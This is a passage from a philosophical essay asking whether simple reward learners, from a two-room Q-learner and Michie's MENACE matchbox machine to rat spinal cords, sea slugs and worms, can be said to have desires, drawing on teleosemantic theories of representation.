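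This is some evidence against the most practical reading of "reward is enough". Haas understands it as a bet that reinforcement learning could reach general intelligence without pre-training. Developers have instead relied on an enormous amount of pre-training, and the lock shows why this helps. A learner that sets 20 switches at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it had read enough about similar locks to get each switch right 90 percent of the time, it would succeed about once in eight attempts, and reward could then strengthen the behavior that worked.

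The same systems also support part of what Silver and colleagues argued in 2021. They said that prediction alone cannot be enough, because it does not tell an agent which action to choose, and that learning from a fixed body of data works best for problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The second stage of training fits this view, since developers use it to get systems to achieve results, not just to continue a text plausibly.

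A defender could go further and say that the people who wrote the text were maximizing reward, so reward was responsible for both stages. This might be true, but it would make the hypothesis very hard to test, which was Haas's worry about explaining the whole mind by value. These systems show that developers found a faster way to produce such abilities than reward alone, but nobody has shown that reward alone could not have produced them, given enough time and a rich enough world.

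Language models do not settle whether such agents have desires either. Predicting the next word is closer to training an image classifier than to reward learning, because the data contain the right answer. On the reward-based theory, any desires would therefore have to depend on the stage of training that uses reward. If developers then freeze the system, nothing it represents can contribute to a learning signal, so the theory seems to imply that it has no desires, even if it goes on to pursue many goals.

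### Whether general agency implies desire

The frozen system shows that, on some theories of desire, a general agent may have no desires. Richens and colleagues define a general agent by how well it achieves goals, without reference to reward or feeling. Such an agent almost certainly has desires on an action-based theory, but on a pleasure-based theory it has them only if it can feel pleasure.

The reward-based theory looks weakest when learning is blocked. Suppose a drug stopped all of a woman's reward learning for an afternoon while she packed for a trip she had planned for months. She would surely still want to go. Schroeder's defenders can say that she is still organized to learn from reward and that the drug only interferes with that learning, as sleep does. But developers could also switch a frozen program's learning back on, so the defenders need to explain why the program loses its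 desires if she keeps hers.

Desire does not seem to require general agency, since a hungry newborn wants food but has few goals. Even *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, which argues that general agents need productive desires, allows that a thermostat has an unproductive desire. Someone who denies that the Q-learner wants food therefore needs a reason other than its narrowness, and has to identify something the newborn has that the Q-learner lacks.

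## Whether a learning table represents what rewards it

The newborn may have a way of representing milk, or at least its taste. The reward-based theory requires such a representation, because on that theory a learner desires food only if representing food helps to drive its learning. So applying the theory to a small program requires knowing whether anything in the program represents food. Readers of the two-room table naturally take 0.75 to be the value of eating, but they get this from the entry's label.

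### Tests of representation

A theory of representation has to allow for mistakes, and the simple view that a state represents whatever causes it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her belief were about whatever causes beliefs of that type, it would be the belief that a cat or a small fox is there, and it would be true. Many theories allow for mistakes by appealing to functions, since something can have a function and fail to perform it.

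In Dretske's version, one state indicates another if, in the right background conditions, it occurs only when the other does. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can get that function when learning gives it control over some behavior because of what it indicates. Ruth Millikan pays more attention to how a representation is useful. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. The splash represents danger because diving has helped beavers when danger was near, and a splash without danger is a false alarm. On her account, functions come from natural selection or learning. Under Shea's test, which Tan applied to the actor-critic learner, they can also come from a designer.

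The table below applies these ideas to the three parts of a Q-learner that might represent something.

| Part of the Q-learner | Does learning give it control because of what it indicates? | Does it have a function that could fix what it represents? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Q-value | Only partly, since the programmer had already put these values in charge of choices | Yes, to match future reward | Yes, when rewards change and the entry does not |
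| Record of the situation | Yes, if a sensor sets it | Yes, to match the learner's surroundings | Yes with a sensor, no in a pure simulation |
| Incoming reward | No, the programmer built it into the update | Perhaps, to mark what the designer wants | Only by the designer's standards |

The stored value is the strongest candidate for a representation. Tan argues that a learner's estimate for an action represents the average reward, and that it is accurate if repeating the action would yield that much on average. By a similar standard, the Q-learner's entry for going on was inaccurate once the food went bad, because it was still 0.225 while the trip was now worth −0.9.

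But this mistake was about reward rather than food. Suppose the programmer replaces the food with a plastic copy and still sends a 1 when the learner eats it. Every accurate entry stays accurate, even though the food is gone. If the programmer instead leaves the food alone and starts sending −1, the entries become wrong. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes model-free actor-critic learners in similar terms, as having only one estimate of the reward to expect from a behavior.

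The brain may store values differently from the Q-learner. Pober describes the reward system as recording values for types of object that the creature has encountered. A monkey's value for apple juice would then be attached to a representation of juice. The Q-learner's values are attached to pairs of situation and action, such as "going on from A", rather than to kinds of food.

### What the record of the room is about

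The record of the room could be about something in the world if a sensor sets it, but it is hard to say what. Dretske discussed a similar problem with ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Dretske was looking for what he called "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seems to be an example if the magnets' function is to indicate water with little oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly.

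Suppose a robot running the Q-learner uses a light sensor to tell bright room B from dark room A. If someone swaps the bulbs, the robot will record B while standing in room A. That is a mistake if the record represents the room, but not if it represents bright light.

Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it. A table does badly on this test. If the programmer adds a smell sensor, the robot's two situations become four, such as "bright with a smell" and "bright without", and it learns values for each separately. Nothing in the table treats two of them as the same room, so the robot does not learn that the smell is another sign of room B. However, Dretske's requirement seems to rule out representations from senses that work without learning, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general rule. The robot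 does better under Millikan's approach. Its record has helped it choose well because the record usually corresponded to the room with the food, so the record might represent that room or the presence of food.

Passing one of these tests may not show much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tyler Burge and others object that, on standard theories of this kind, too many things count as representations. Shea requires a system to produce its result in response to a range of inputs, and even a plant that closes its flowers in either cold or darkness does this to a small degree. The plant would still have to meet his other conditions, but critics think that even all of them together are too weak.

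### Renaming the rooms

Suppose a second programmer uses the two-room code for a cleaning robot. Room A becomes the hall, room B becomes a closet with a charging dock, and eating becomes charging the battery, which brings a reward of 1.

| Entry after the second run | In the first program | In the second program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | Going on to room B | Rolling to the closet |
| 0 | Stopping in room A | Staying in the hall |
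| 0.75 | Eating | Charging |

Every prediction error and every entry is the same in all four runs. A third programmer could send the 1 when the program switches off a painfully loud alarm, and the numbers would again be the same. But if the three learners want anything outside themselves, the first presumably wants food, the second wants charge and the third wants the noise to stop. So nothing inside the table determines what a learner wants, or even whether it is trying to get something or get away from something.

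The reward signal doesn't settle what the table represents either. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that reward in these models is a number tied only to a moment, so something else has to connect it to an object. The simplest theory she considers connects it to whatever is present when the reward arrives. But when the cleaning robot gets its reward of 1, the dock's hum, the green light and the dark closet are all present along with the electricity, so this theory doesn't single out the electricity.

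The Q-learner that computes its own reward comes slightly closer to representing what rewards it, because its extra line of code specifies one combination of situation and action, eating in room B. But these terms are also names, and the line would work exactly as before if the programmer changed them to "closet" and "charge". To find out what the line rewards, someone would have to look at what makes the record change to B and what happens when the program produces the output named for eating.

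### The reply that people depend on the world too

It may be unfair to expect a table to determine what it is about, because a human brain may not do so either. On Putnam's distant planet, the liquid that looks and tastes like water is something else. If a thirsty woman there had a brain in exactly the same state as that of a thirsty woman on Earth, she would want that other liquid, while the woman on Earth would want water. Defenders of teleological theories tend to accept that physical replicas can differ in what their thoughts are about. If so, renaming the rooms shows only that something outside the table helps determine what it is about, which is also true of the woman's brain.

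This reply works better for robots than for simulations. If a robot has docked a hundred times, the real electricity it received has shaped its table. The original two-room program has never encountered food, since its "food" is a line of code that returns a 1. Someone could say that the program wants that line to run, but that desire would be very different from wanting something to eat.

Even the robot's three numbers depend far more on its surroundings for their meaning than the woman's thought of water does. Her thought is connected with thirst, rain, washing and tea, so a scientist who knew all these connections could work out that she wanted some clear, drinkable liquid, and would need to look at her surroundings only to find out which one. The same scientist could not tell from the robot's numbers whether it was seeking electricity, food or silence.

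Philosophers also disagree about which links to the world count toward representation. Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident in a swamp to form a perfect physical replica of him. On standard teleological theories, this Swampman's brain states are about nothing, because they have no history of selection or learning. A programmer could easily make a table with no such history by running a random number generator until it happened to produce 0.225, 0 and 0.75. On these theories, the numbers would represent nothing, even though a robot using them would make the same choices as one that had learned them.

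Schroeder wants to avoid making minds depend on history. His *New norms for teleosemantics* (2004) proposes that functions in the brain come from cybernetic governance (roughly, regulation by feedback) rather than natural selection. If this extends to programs, the numbers in a swamp table could acquire a function as soon as the update rule began to correct them. Schroeder may therefore have made it easier for small learners to meet the representation requirement of his own reward-based theory.

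Even a creature with the right history can be linked to several things at once. Paul Pietroski invented the kimu, color-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. The kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the rising sun. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favors the mutation only for that reason. Pietroski thinks the kimu want to see something red. They would eagerly walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state represents an absence of snorf. On Karen Neander's theory, what a sensory state represents depends on what the senses evolved to respond to, so the state represents red.

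Suppose an engineer wants a solar-powered robot to sit by the window, so she bases its reward on its light sensor. The robot learns to go to the window, where it also charges. If someone puts a bright lamp in a cupboard, the robot may learn to sit there until its battery runs out. A follower of Millikan could say that the robot wants charge, if learning that helps it keep running can play the role of natural selection. Pietroski's approach implies that it wants light. This seems the better answer, since light would keep driving the robot's learning in the cupboard. But the engineer would then have been wrong about what the robot wanted, and couldn't have discovered this from the table.

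On Papineau's theory of desire, a desire is for the effect it has the function of producing, which for learned desires is a condition that has recently been rewarding. A person's desire for food leads to bodily movements, eating, the uptake of nutrients and better chances of survival, so the theory needs a way to tell which of these the desire is for. The Q-learner's entry for going on raises the same problem, since it leads to arriving in B, eating and receiving a 1. Papineau later proposed choosing the most immediate effect at a certain level of analysis, but it is controversial whether that works for people.

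### Values in how a learner divides its situations

Renaming the rooms does not change how the table divides up the world. Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values can lie in such divisions. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and is now an atheist who sees no point in separating meat from dairy. When Masha plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she may end up eating something different than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still holds her old values in a way, although she sincerely rejects them.

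A table's divisions can also show what a learner was designed to do. Aronowitz imagines three agents in a hedge maze, one that trims the hedges, one that finds its way out and one that clears the paths. Someone could guess which was which just from what each keeps track of, because the trimmer has to record the height of the hedges and the path-clearer has to record the weight of the obstacles. Similarly, a table with separate rows for hot and cold meals suggests that its designer thought temperature mattered to the reward.

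The rows also limit what a learner can pursue. Suppose half the meals in room B are hot and bring a reward of 1, half are cold and bring −1, and leaving brings 0. If the table has one row for room B, the value of eating fluctuates around 0, so the learner has no consistent reason to eat or to leave. With separate rows for hot and cold meals, the learner comes to eat when the meal is hot and leave when it is cold, for an average reward of 0.5.

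Aronowitz describes a similar problem in a man named Hamza, who always chooses the option that is best for birds. But when he buys windows, he compares single panes with double panes and ignores the coating, which matters much more to birds. On the usual view, Hamza cares about birds but has divided up his options badly. Aronowitz instead calls someone who keeps doing this ambivalent, because his way of dividing up the world leaves out the birds that his explicit values favor.

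Aronowitz treats the maze agents differently. Their designer chose the divisions to suit the reward and the amount of computation each way of dividing the maze would require, so the divisions only reflect values that lie elsewhere. Human divisions have other sources. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz takes findings like this to show that people's divisions carry information that can't be worked out from what they currently find rewarding.

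A Q-learner could fit much the same description. Suppose a programmer trains one to keep meat and dairy apart, then deletes that part of the reward but keeps the rows that distinguish the two. The current reward doesn't explain the distinction between the rows, but the program's past does. Yet once further training has evened out the entries, it is very hard to believe that the program still cares about keeping meat and dairy apart. Masha is a more convincing case because her old question still affects what she has for lunch, and because she has beliefs and feelings that could conflict with it. Aronowitz's view may well be right about people, but it does little to support the claim that the table represents what rewards it.

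### Whose reward it is

Even if the incoming reward represents something, it may not belong to the learner. In the textbook setup that Butlin describes, the environment consists of rules for which situation comes next and how much reward follows, so the reward comes from outside the learner. By contrast, Aronowitz notes that a person's reward comes from inside. On Pober's account, the human reward system calculates reward from the person's own perceptions, thoughts and signals from inside the body.

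A programmer can move the reward rule into a Q-learner without changing any of its numbers, and on the reward-based theory this may be enough to give the program a desire. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency in general depends on choices like this. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They claim that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment that the system itself does not settle. They call a set of such commitments a reference frame.

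The boundary between the learner and its environment is the easiest to illustrate. Suppose a random number generator takes over in room A on one turn in ten and picks between going on and stopping with equal chances. The machine is the same whether the generator counts as part of the learner or part of the environment, but the correct values differ. If the generator is part of the learner, going on means actually going to room B and has a correct value of 0.9. If it is part of the environment, the learner only chooses to go on, and ends up in room B 95 percent of the time. Choosing to go on then has a correct value of 0.855, and choosing to stop has a value of 0.045, because the generator sometimes sends the learner to the food anyway. Abel and colleagues cite a more general result by Nan Jiang that even the best policy can depend on where the boundary is.

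They argue that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which causes the observer includes in a model of it. Goals are also hard to pin down. A reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since no behavior could do better than another. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to rule out such goals. A trained Q-learner does different things in different rooms but always does the same thing in the same room, so an observer could count it as either adaptive or fixed.

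If desire requires agency, or a boundary with the reward rule inside it, then desire also seems to be relative to a frame. This wouldn't make it unreal, just as a passenger asleep on a train really is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Physicists have exact rules for converting one description into the other, but Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a frame, and a formal proof of their claim, to future work. Until someone supplies these, it is hard to tell which facts about a learner hold in every frame.

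The case of people also counts against the idea that all boundaries are equally good. Someone could draw a boundary around most of Juan's brain but leave out his dopamine cells, so that the rest of his brain received its learning signal from outside. Nobody would conclude that Juan doesn't want his partner's approval. It is better to conclude that this boundary is a bad one for questions about what Juan wants, because he dances, eats and sleeps as a whole. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention Dennett's view that it can be useful to understand some systems as agents.

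A more specific test is whether the source of the reward would go with the learner if someone moved it. A dog that moves to a new owner still finds liver rewarding, and a robot with a light sensor still gets its reward from light in another building. But if a trainer sends a robot a 1 whenever she likes what it does, the robot loses its source of reward when she goes home, and any desire involved seems to be hers. This test agrees with common sense about the dog and the trainer, but it doesn't settle much about a bare program, because the programmer decides what to copy along with it.

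### When the signal is also the target

If the reward does belong to the learner, the learner both learns from it and maximizes it. In people, by contrast, de Font-Reaulx holds that reward signals are only evidence about a deeper quantity, basic value. He develops this view in response to a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in a human being, since it should be simple enough for a newborn to learn from but also be what a person is ultimately trying to get.

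Some theorists identify reward with inborn signals, such as those that food and injury cause. On this view, science and love are only means to more of these signals, and the ideal life would consist of pressing a button that produced them. Others identify reward with achieving the goals that people acquire, such as the well-being of their children. This leads to a regress, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, which would need an earlier goal to guide it. On de Font-Reaulx's view, people learn about basic value from inborn signals. A signal from a button is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows where it comes from can discount it.

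The two-room learner can't do this. Suppose room A has a third option, a switch that sends a reward of 2 and ends the episode. After enough tries, the switch's value in the table approaches 2, compared with 0.9 for going on to the food. The learner then chooses the switch except when exploring. The program has no information about where the 2 came from and no way to use such information, because only the reward and its own estimates can change the table.

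The update rule itself allows the signal to differ from the target. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary table learning can settle on the correct values even when the signals are only evidence of basic value, as long as they are right on average. Suppose eating has a basic value of 1, but the signal is 0.5 after half the meals and 1.5 after the rest. With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the entry for eating still settles at 1. The method fails if the signals are systematically misleading, for example if basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

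So the same few lines of code can run whether or not there is a separate target, and something other than the code must determine whether there is one. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. In his example, Kurt optimizes for holiness, which can explain what he does even if nothing in the world is holy. But something in Kurt's mind must represent holiness, and a standard Q-learner contains nothing that could represent a target other than reward.

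The learner might still want something. Someone with an itch wants it to stop, and there may be no difference between the itch stopping and its seeming to stop. If the signal and the target of a real desire can be the same thing, then perhaps a Q-learner wants reward itself. The three programs with different labels would then want the same thing, and it wouldn't matter that their tables don't represent food, batteries or alarms.

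However, this is hard to combine with the reward-based theory, on which the learner must represent what it desires. The person with the itch can think about it when it isn't there and dread its return. The incoming reward is just a number that the program uses, and it doesn't represent itself. The stored values more plausibly represent reward, since they can be wrong about how much is coming. But they are forecasts, so a defender who relies on them must accept something like Pober's view that a desire can consist partly in a prediction. The desire would then be for a high number, and the switch in room A would satisfy the learner as well as any amount of food would.

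## The same learning in matchboxes, spinal cords and sea slugs

A Q-learner with a table of three numbers may represent too little to want food. But some living things also learn from reward or punishment with very little machinery, and anyone who denies that the Q-learner wants anything should be ready to say whether the same is true of them. Saying that one is a machine and the other an animal is not enough without explaining why that difference matters.

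### Beads and matchboxes

A learner doesn't have to be a computer program, or even use electricity. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, describes MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and colored beads that learned to play noughts and crosses. It always moved first, and each of its 287 boxes stood for one position it could face, with rotated and mirrored positions counted only once. To choose a move, Michie shook the box for the current position and tilted it. The color of the first bead to reach the front showed which square to take.

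After a defeat, he removed the chosen bead from every box the machine had used in that game. After a draw he added one bead of the same color to each, and after a win he added three. The box for the first move started with four beads each for a corner, a side and the center, so the chance of a corner was one in three. A win after a corner opening raised that chance to 7 in 15, or 47 percent, and a defeat lowered it to 3 in 11, or 27 percent. Boxes for later moves started with fewer beads, because a late move is more likely to be responsible for the result. A box for the fourth move might hold three beads, one for each empty square, so a single defeat could rule out a move permanently.

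MENACE played its first tournament against Michie, 220 games over two days. It lost easily at first, but after the 20th game it was drawing consistently. Michie then began to play unsound moves to trap it, which worked until it learned to counter those too. He gave up after losing eight games out of ten.

On the reward-based theory, the boxes almost certainly desire nothing. Each box has a game position drawn on its front, but only Michie looked at the drawings. He also judged who had won, so the boxes are like a learner that receives its reward as just a number. The beads set the chance of each move directly rather than estimating reward. A win added three beads however often the machine had won before, so MENACE had no prediction error.

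A simulation on a Pegasus 2 computer came closer to meeting the theory's conditions. It kept track of the board and played both sides, at about a game a second. Michie later changed it to compare each result with an average of past results, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a defeat as −1. A draw made the moves that led to it more likely if the average was −0.5, and less likely if it was 0.5. This comparison is close to a bandit learner's prediction error. So under the theory, the program has a better claim to want to win than the boxes do, largely because it does the work that Michie used to do by hand.

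### Legs that learn without a brain

In *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects*, Horridge suspended headless cockroaches and locusts so that a leg received regular shocks while its foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insects kept the leg raised for longer and longer.

Shocks might make a leg stay up without any learning. To test this, Horridge connected a second insect, called a yoked control, to the first, so that it got the same shocks at the same moments regardless of where its own leg was. Only the first insect could learn that lowering its foot brings on the shock. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated each pair and shocked each insect only when its own leg was too low. The first insects received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at the start. The results were similar when he trained one leg and tested another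 on a different segment of the body.

*What does the headless cockroach remember?* (Willner, 1978) explains a flaw in this control, using an argument by R. M. Church. Suppose some insects raise a leg after two shocks, others need ten, and none learns anything. If a slow insect is the first of a pair, the shocks continue until its leg goes up. If it is the yoked partner of a fast one, the shocks stop after two and its leg stays down. Over many pairs, more of the first insects than their partners will end up with a raised leg.

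Willner also got the basic result. In an easy version of the task, trained insects had a foot in the salt solution, which triggered the shock, for about 7 seconds of each minute, compared with 42 for their partners. Headless cockroaches could also learn to lower a leg, which is harder to explain as a reflex because a shock usually makes the leg rise. But the longer shocks that worked best for this also pulled the leg down. Insects that seemed to remember how to lift a leg had an easier task the second time, because the leg had not yet sunk back to where it started. Willner concluded that the insects don't remember the correct response for even 15 minutes, and left open whether they learn at all.

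If they do learn, their poor memory is no reason to deny that they are averse to shock. On the reward-based theory, the aversion lies in whatever makes a shock drive learning, and that could remain after the insect has forgotten what it learned.

The evidence from rats is stronger. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, review experiments in which researchers cut a rat's spinal cord in the upper back and then shocked a hind leg whenever it was extended. The rats kept the leg bent for longer and longer, but yoked rats did not. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* describes a third group that received no shocks at first. When all three groups could later control the shock, the trained rats learned faster than the previously unshocked rats, and the yoked rats failed to learn. Uncontrollable shock had impaired the yoked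 rats for more than 24 hours. Horridge's experiment had only two groups, so an impairment like this in the partners could look like learning in the trained animals.

Work on mice suggests that the memory is in the cord itself. *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, describes how researchers silenced one group of spinal neurons the day after training, and the cords then behaved as if they had never learned. When the researchers stimulated those neurons instead, the legs reached the safe position 80 percent faster.

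Whether the cord has an aversion, according to the reward-based theory, depends partly on how it learns. The cord receives signals about the leg's position, and these could represent that position. A defender of the theory could still ask for evidence that the cord calculates a prediction error and does not merely strengthen a reflex. Grau and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. They report that the cord learns less about a weak signal before a shock when a stronger signal accompanies it. A shared prediction error would have this effect, because learning about the stronger signal soon leaves little error to drive learning about the weaker one, though psychologists have often explained such results by attention. It is also unclear what the cord would want. Grau and colleagues found that the start of the shock drives the learning, not its end, which counts against the obvious answer,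 relief from the shock.

Suppose a man with a severed spinal cord has a leg that learns in this way. He can't feel the shocks, and he has no wish to keep the leg bent. Any aversion would belong to the lower part of his spinal cord, so his body would contain two sets of desires. That is at least as hard to believe as the claim that a Q-learner wants to eat.

### From a sea slug to a single neuron

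The sea slug *Aplysia* bites at random when looking for seaweed. A nerve from its gullet fires in bursts when it swallows food, but hardly at all when a bite catches nothing. Researchers in Houston implanted electrodes in slugs and stimulated this nerve after every bite, as if each bite had caught food. A second group received the same stimulation at times unrelated to their bites, and a third received none. After ten minutes of training, the slugs rewarded for biting bit more often than either other group. They still did so a day later, without any further stimulation.

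According to *Context-dependent mechanical reconfiguration is necessary for multifunctional behavior*, about 2,000 neurons control the slug's feeding. One of them, B51, helps determine whether a mouth movement swallows food or rejects it. After the training, it took less electric current to trigger B51 in the rewarded slugs than in the yoked ones.

The same learning occurs in feeding circuits removed from sea slugs. *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning* reports an experiment on seven pairs of these circuits. In each pair, researchers stimulated the nerve in one circuit whenever that circuit produced the activity pattern that goes with swallowing. The median increase in this pattern was 0.27 per minute in the rewarded circuits and 0.10 in their yoked partners. A drug that blocks dopamine prevents this sort of learning.

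The Houston researchers then grew B51 alone in a dish. They triggered it seven times in ten minutes and gave it a puff of dopamine each time. In one cell, the current needed to trigger it fell from 0.8 to 0.5 nanoamperes. Dopamine delivered 40 seconds late had no such effect.

The reward-based theory gives plausible results at both ends of this series. The nerve signal in the whole slug can be wrong, since electrodes produced it when there was no food and the slug learned as if it had eaten. The signal therefore arguably represents food, and if it does, the theory implies that the slug wants food. The neuron in the dish gets its dopamine directly from the experimenters and has nothing that could represent food, so the theory implies that it doesn't want any. The isolated circuit is a harder case because it still has the nerve and so meets the theory's conditions about as well as the slug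 does, yet few people would say that a clump of cells in a dish wants food.

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans*, a 2025 review, describes a test in which worms found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze for five trials, then had five trials without food. Ordinary worms were more likely to choose the arm where the food had been. Dopamine-deficient mutants were much less likely to do so, although they had behaved normally while the food was there.

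These mutants suggest a harder case for the theory than that of the woman whose reward learning a drug had blocked. The theory's defenders can say that she is still organized to learn from reward, but they couldn't say that of a worm that had lost reward learning altogether and still crawled to food and ate it. It seems more natural to say that this worm and an ordinary one both want food, or that neither does, and that only the ordinary one learns from it.

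The Universitat de Girona describes research suggesting that alpha conditioning may explain apparently complex learning in ordinary *C. elegans* worms. In alpha conditioning, a signal that already causes a response comes to cause a stronger one.

### Judging machines and animals alike

One way to be consistent is to accept that every learner that meets the theory's conditions has desires, whatever it is made of. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) holds that the principles of learning from prediction errors apply to biological and artificial systems alike. That supports treating both kinds of system alike as learners. Someone who extends this equal treatment to desire has to accept that the clump of cells has desires, and probably that the injured man's spinal cord does too if it turns out to calculate a prediction error.

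The opposite choice is to deny that reward learning is enough for desire in any of them. This still allows the slug to want things. It might want seaweed because it feels hunger, for example, and would then want it even if it could not learn. But someone who takes this view can't use the learning experiments alone as evidence that the slug wants seaweed.

The spinal cord also helps the reductio against the theory. Most people would be as reluctant to attribute desires to a piece of spinal cord as to a Q-learner, even though the cord is alive and made of nerve cells. A defender of the theory therefore can't explain this reluctance only as prejudice against machines. People might instead be prejudiced in favor of brains, but the defender would have to argue for that separately.

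### Looking for a difference that matters

Anyone who claims that the slug has desires but the program lacks them needs to identify a difference between the two. The table compares five learners on four possible differences.

| Learner | Learning chemistry shared with human brains | A body to maintain | Complete in itself | Evidence of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE | No | No | No, it needs an operator | None |
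| Two-room Q-learner | No | No | Yes | None |
| Isolated rat spinal cord | Yes | Only as part of the rat | No | None |
| Sea slug | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Neuron B51 in a dish | Yes | No | No | None |

Chemistry is the easiest difference to check. The slug's reward learning uses dopamine, as ours does, and the rat's spinal cord uses NMDA receptors, molecules on nerve cells that are also important for memory in the brain. This chemistry would matter if desire were a natural kind with a chemical essence, as water is. But the neuron in the dish wants nothing despite having the right chemistry, and an intelligent alien might want a great deal without it. Unless the comparison with water holds, requiring this chemistry looks like an arbitrary way to exclude programs.

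A body to maintain is a better candidate because it explains why food matters to the slug. Melanie Challenger, whom Downes quotes and disagrees with, traces intelligent action to bodies that "must preserve their own conditions for existence." The slug's feeding circuit responds to its body's needs. *A brain-gut excitatory peptide/CCHamide homolog regulates satiation and motivational state transitions*, published in 2026, identifies a chemical in the gut and nervous system that reduces how much the slug eats and alters the activity of neurons in that circuit. The two-room learner, by contrast, gets the same reward from a meal no matter how many it has already had.

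A programmer could make the reward shrink as a number labeled "fullness" rises, but nothing would happen to the program if it never ate. A robot that has to recharge is more like the slug, but a flat battery only stops the robot, while a slug without food eventually dies. This difference supports the view that desire requires more than reward learning. However, it better explains why eating is good for the slug than why the slug wants to eat. People want many things that do nothing for their bodies, and some people want to die.

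Attaching a learner to a living body is not enough for desire either. Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan, in *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, connected a reinforcement learner to a living *C. elegans* by using light to control the worm's neurons. The program learned to guide the worm to a target. The combined system had reward learning, nerve cells and a living body, but the program's reward had nothing to do with keeping the worm alive. If a body matters to desire, the learner's reward must presumably be related to that body's needs.

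The appeal to integration within a whole animal works best for the spinal cord. In experiments described in *Metaplasticity and behavior*, researchers gave animals food for producing a stronger reflex in a leg muscle. After long training, the stronger reflex remained even when the researchers cut the spinal cord. The cord stored the result, but the whole animal, brain included, wanted the food. *Retiring the “Cinderella view”* (2021) argues more generally that the cord and the brain together make up the system that thinks. On that view, the cord could contribute to a rat's desires without having any of its own.

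This requirement is reasonable even apart from programs, since we already say that Juan, not his dopamine cells, wants approval. But it doesn't exclude the Q-learner, which isn't part of anything larger. A critic could require a learner to combine many needs and abilities, but learners can do this to different degrees, so that would support gradualism more than the view that the Q-learner has no desires at all.

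The presence or absence of feeling would explain most of these reactions. The injured man doesn't feel the shocks, and there is no reason to think the neuron in the dish feels anything. Smithies and Weiss give this explanation independent support by connecting basic desires with feeling on the basis of human cases. If they are right, reward learning is not enough for desire, in a program or an animal.

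It is hard to find out what feels. Allen (2004) argues in *Animal pain* that an animal's response to something harmful does not by itself show conscious pain, because isolated spinal cords can learn in complex ways. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a paper about pain in fish, proposes a stricter test, which requires learning an arbitrary new response for a reward. Changing the form or timing of an inborn response, which a spinal cord can do, is not enough. But a Q-learner passes this test easily, since a programmer can attach the reward to any output. Grau and colleagues doubt that the two kinds of learning are so sharply distinct even in animals, because a rat that learns to press a bar for food is also building on tendencies it already had.

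So someone who thinks desire depends on feeling can't settle whether the slug wants seaweed by showing that it learns from reward. They would need other evidence that it feels something when it eats. Until they have it, they should be nearly as unsure whether it wants seaweed as whether it feels.
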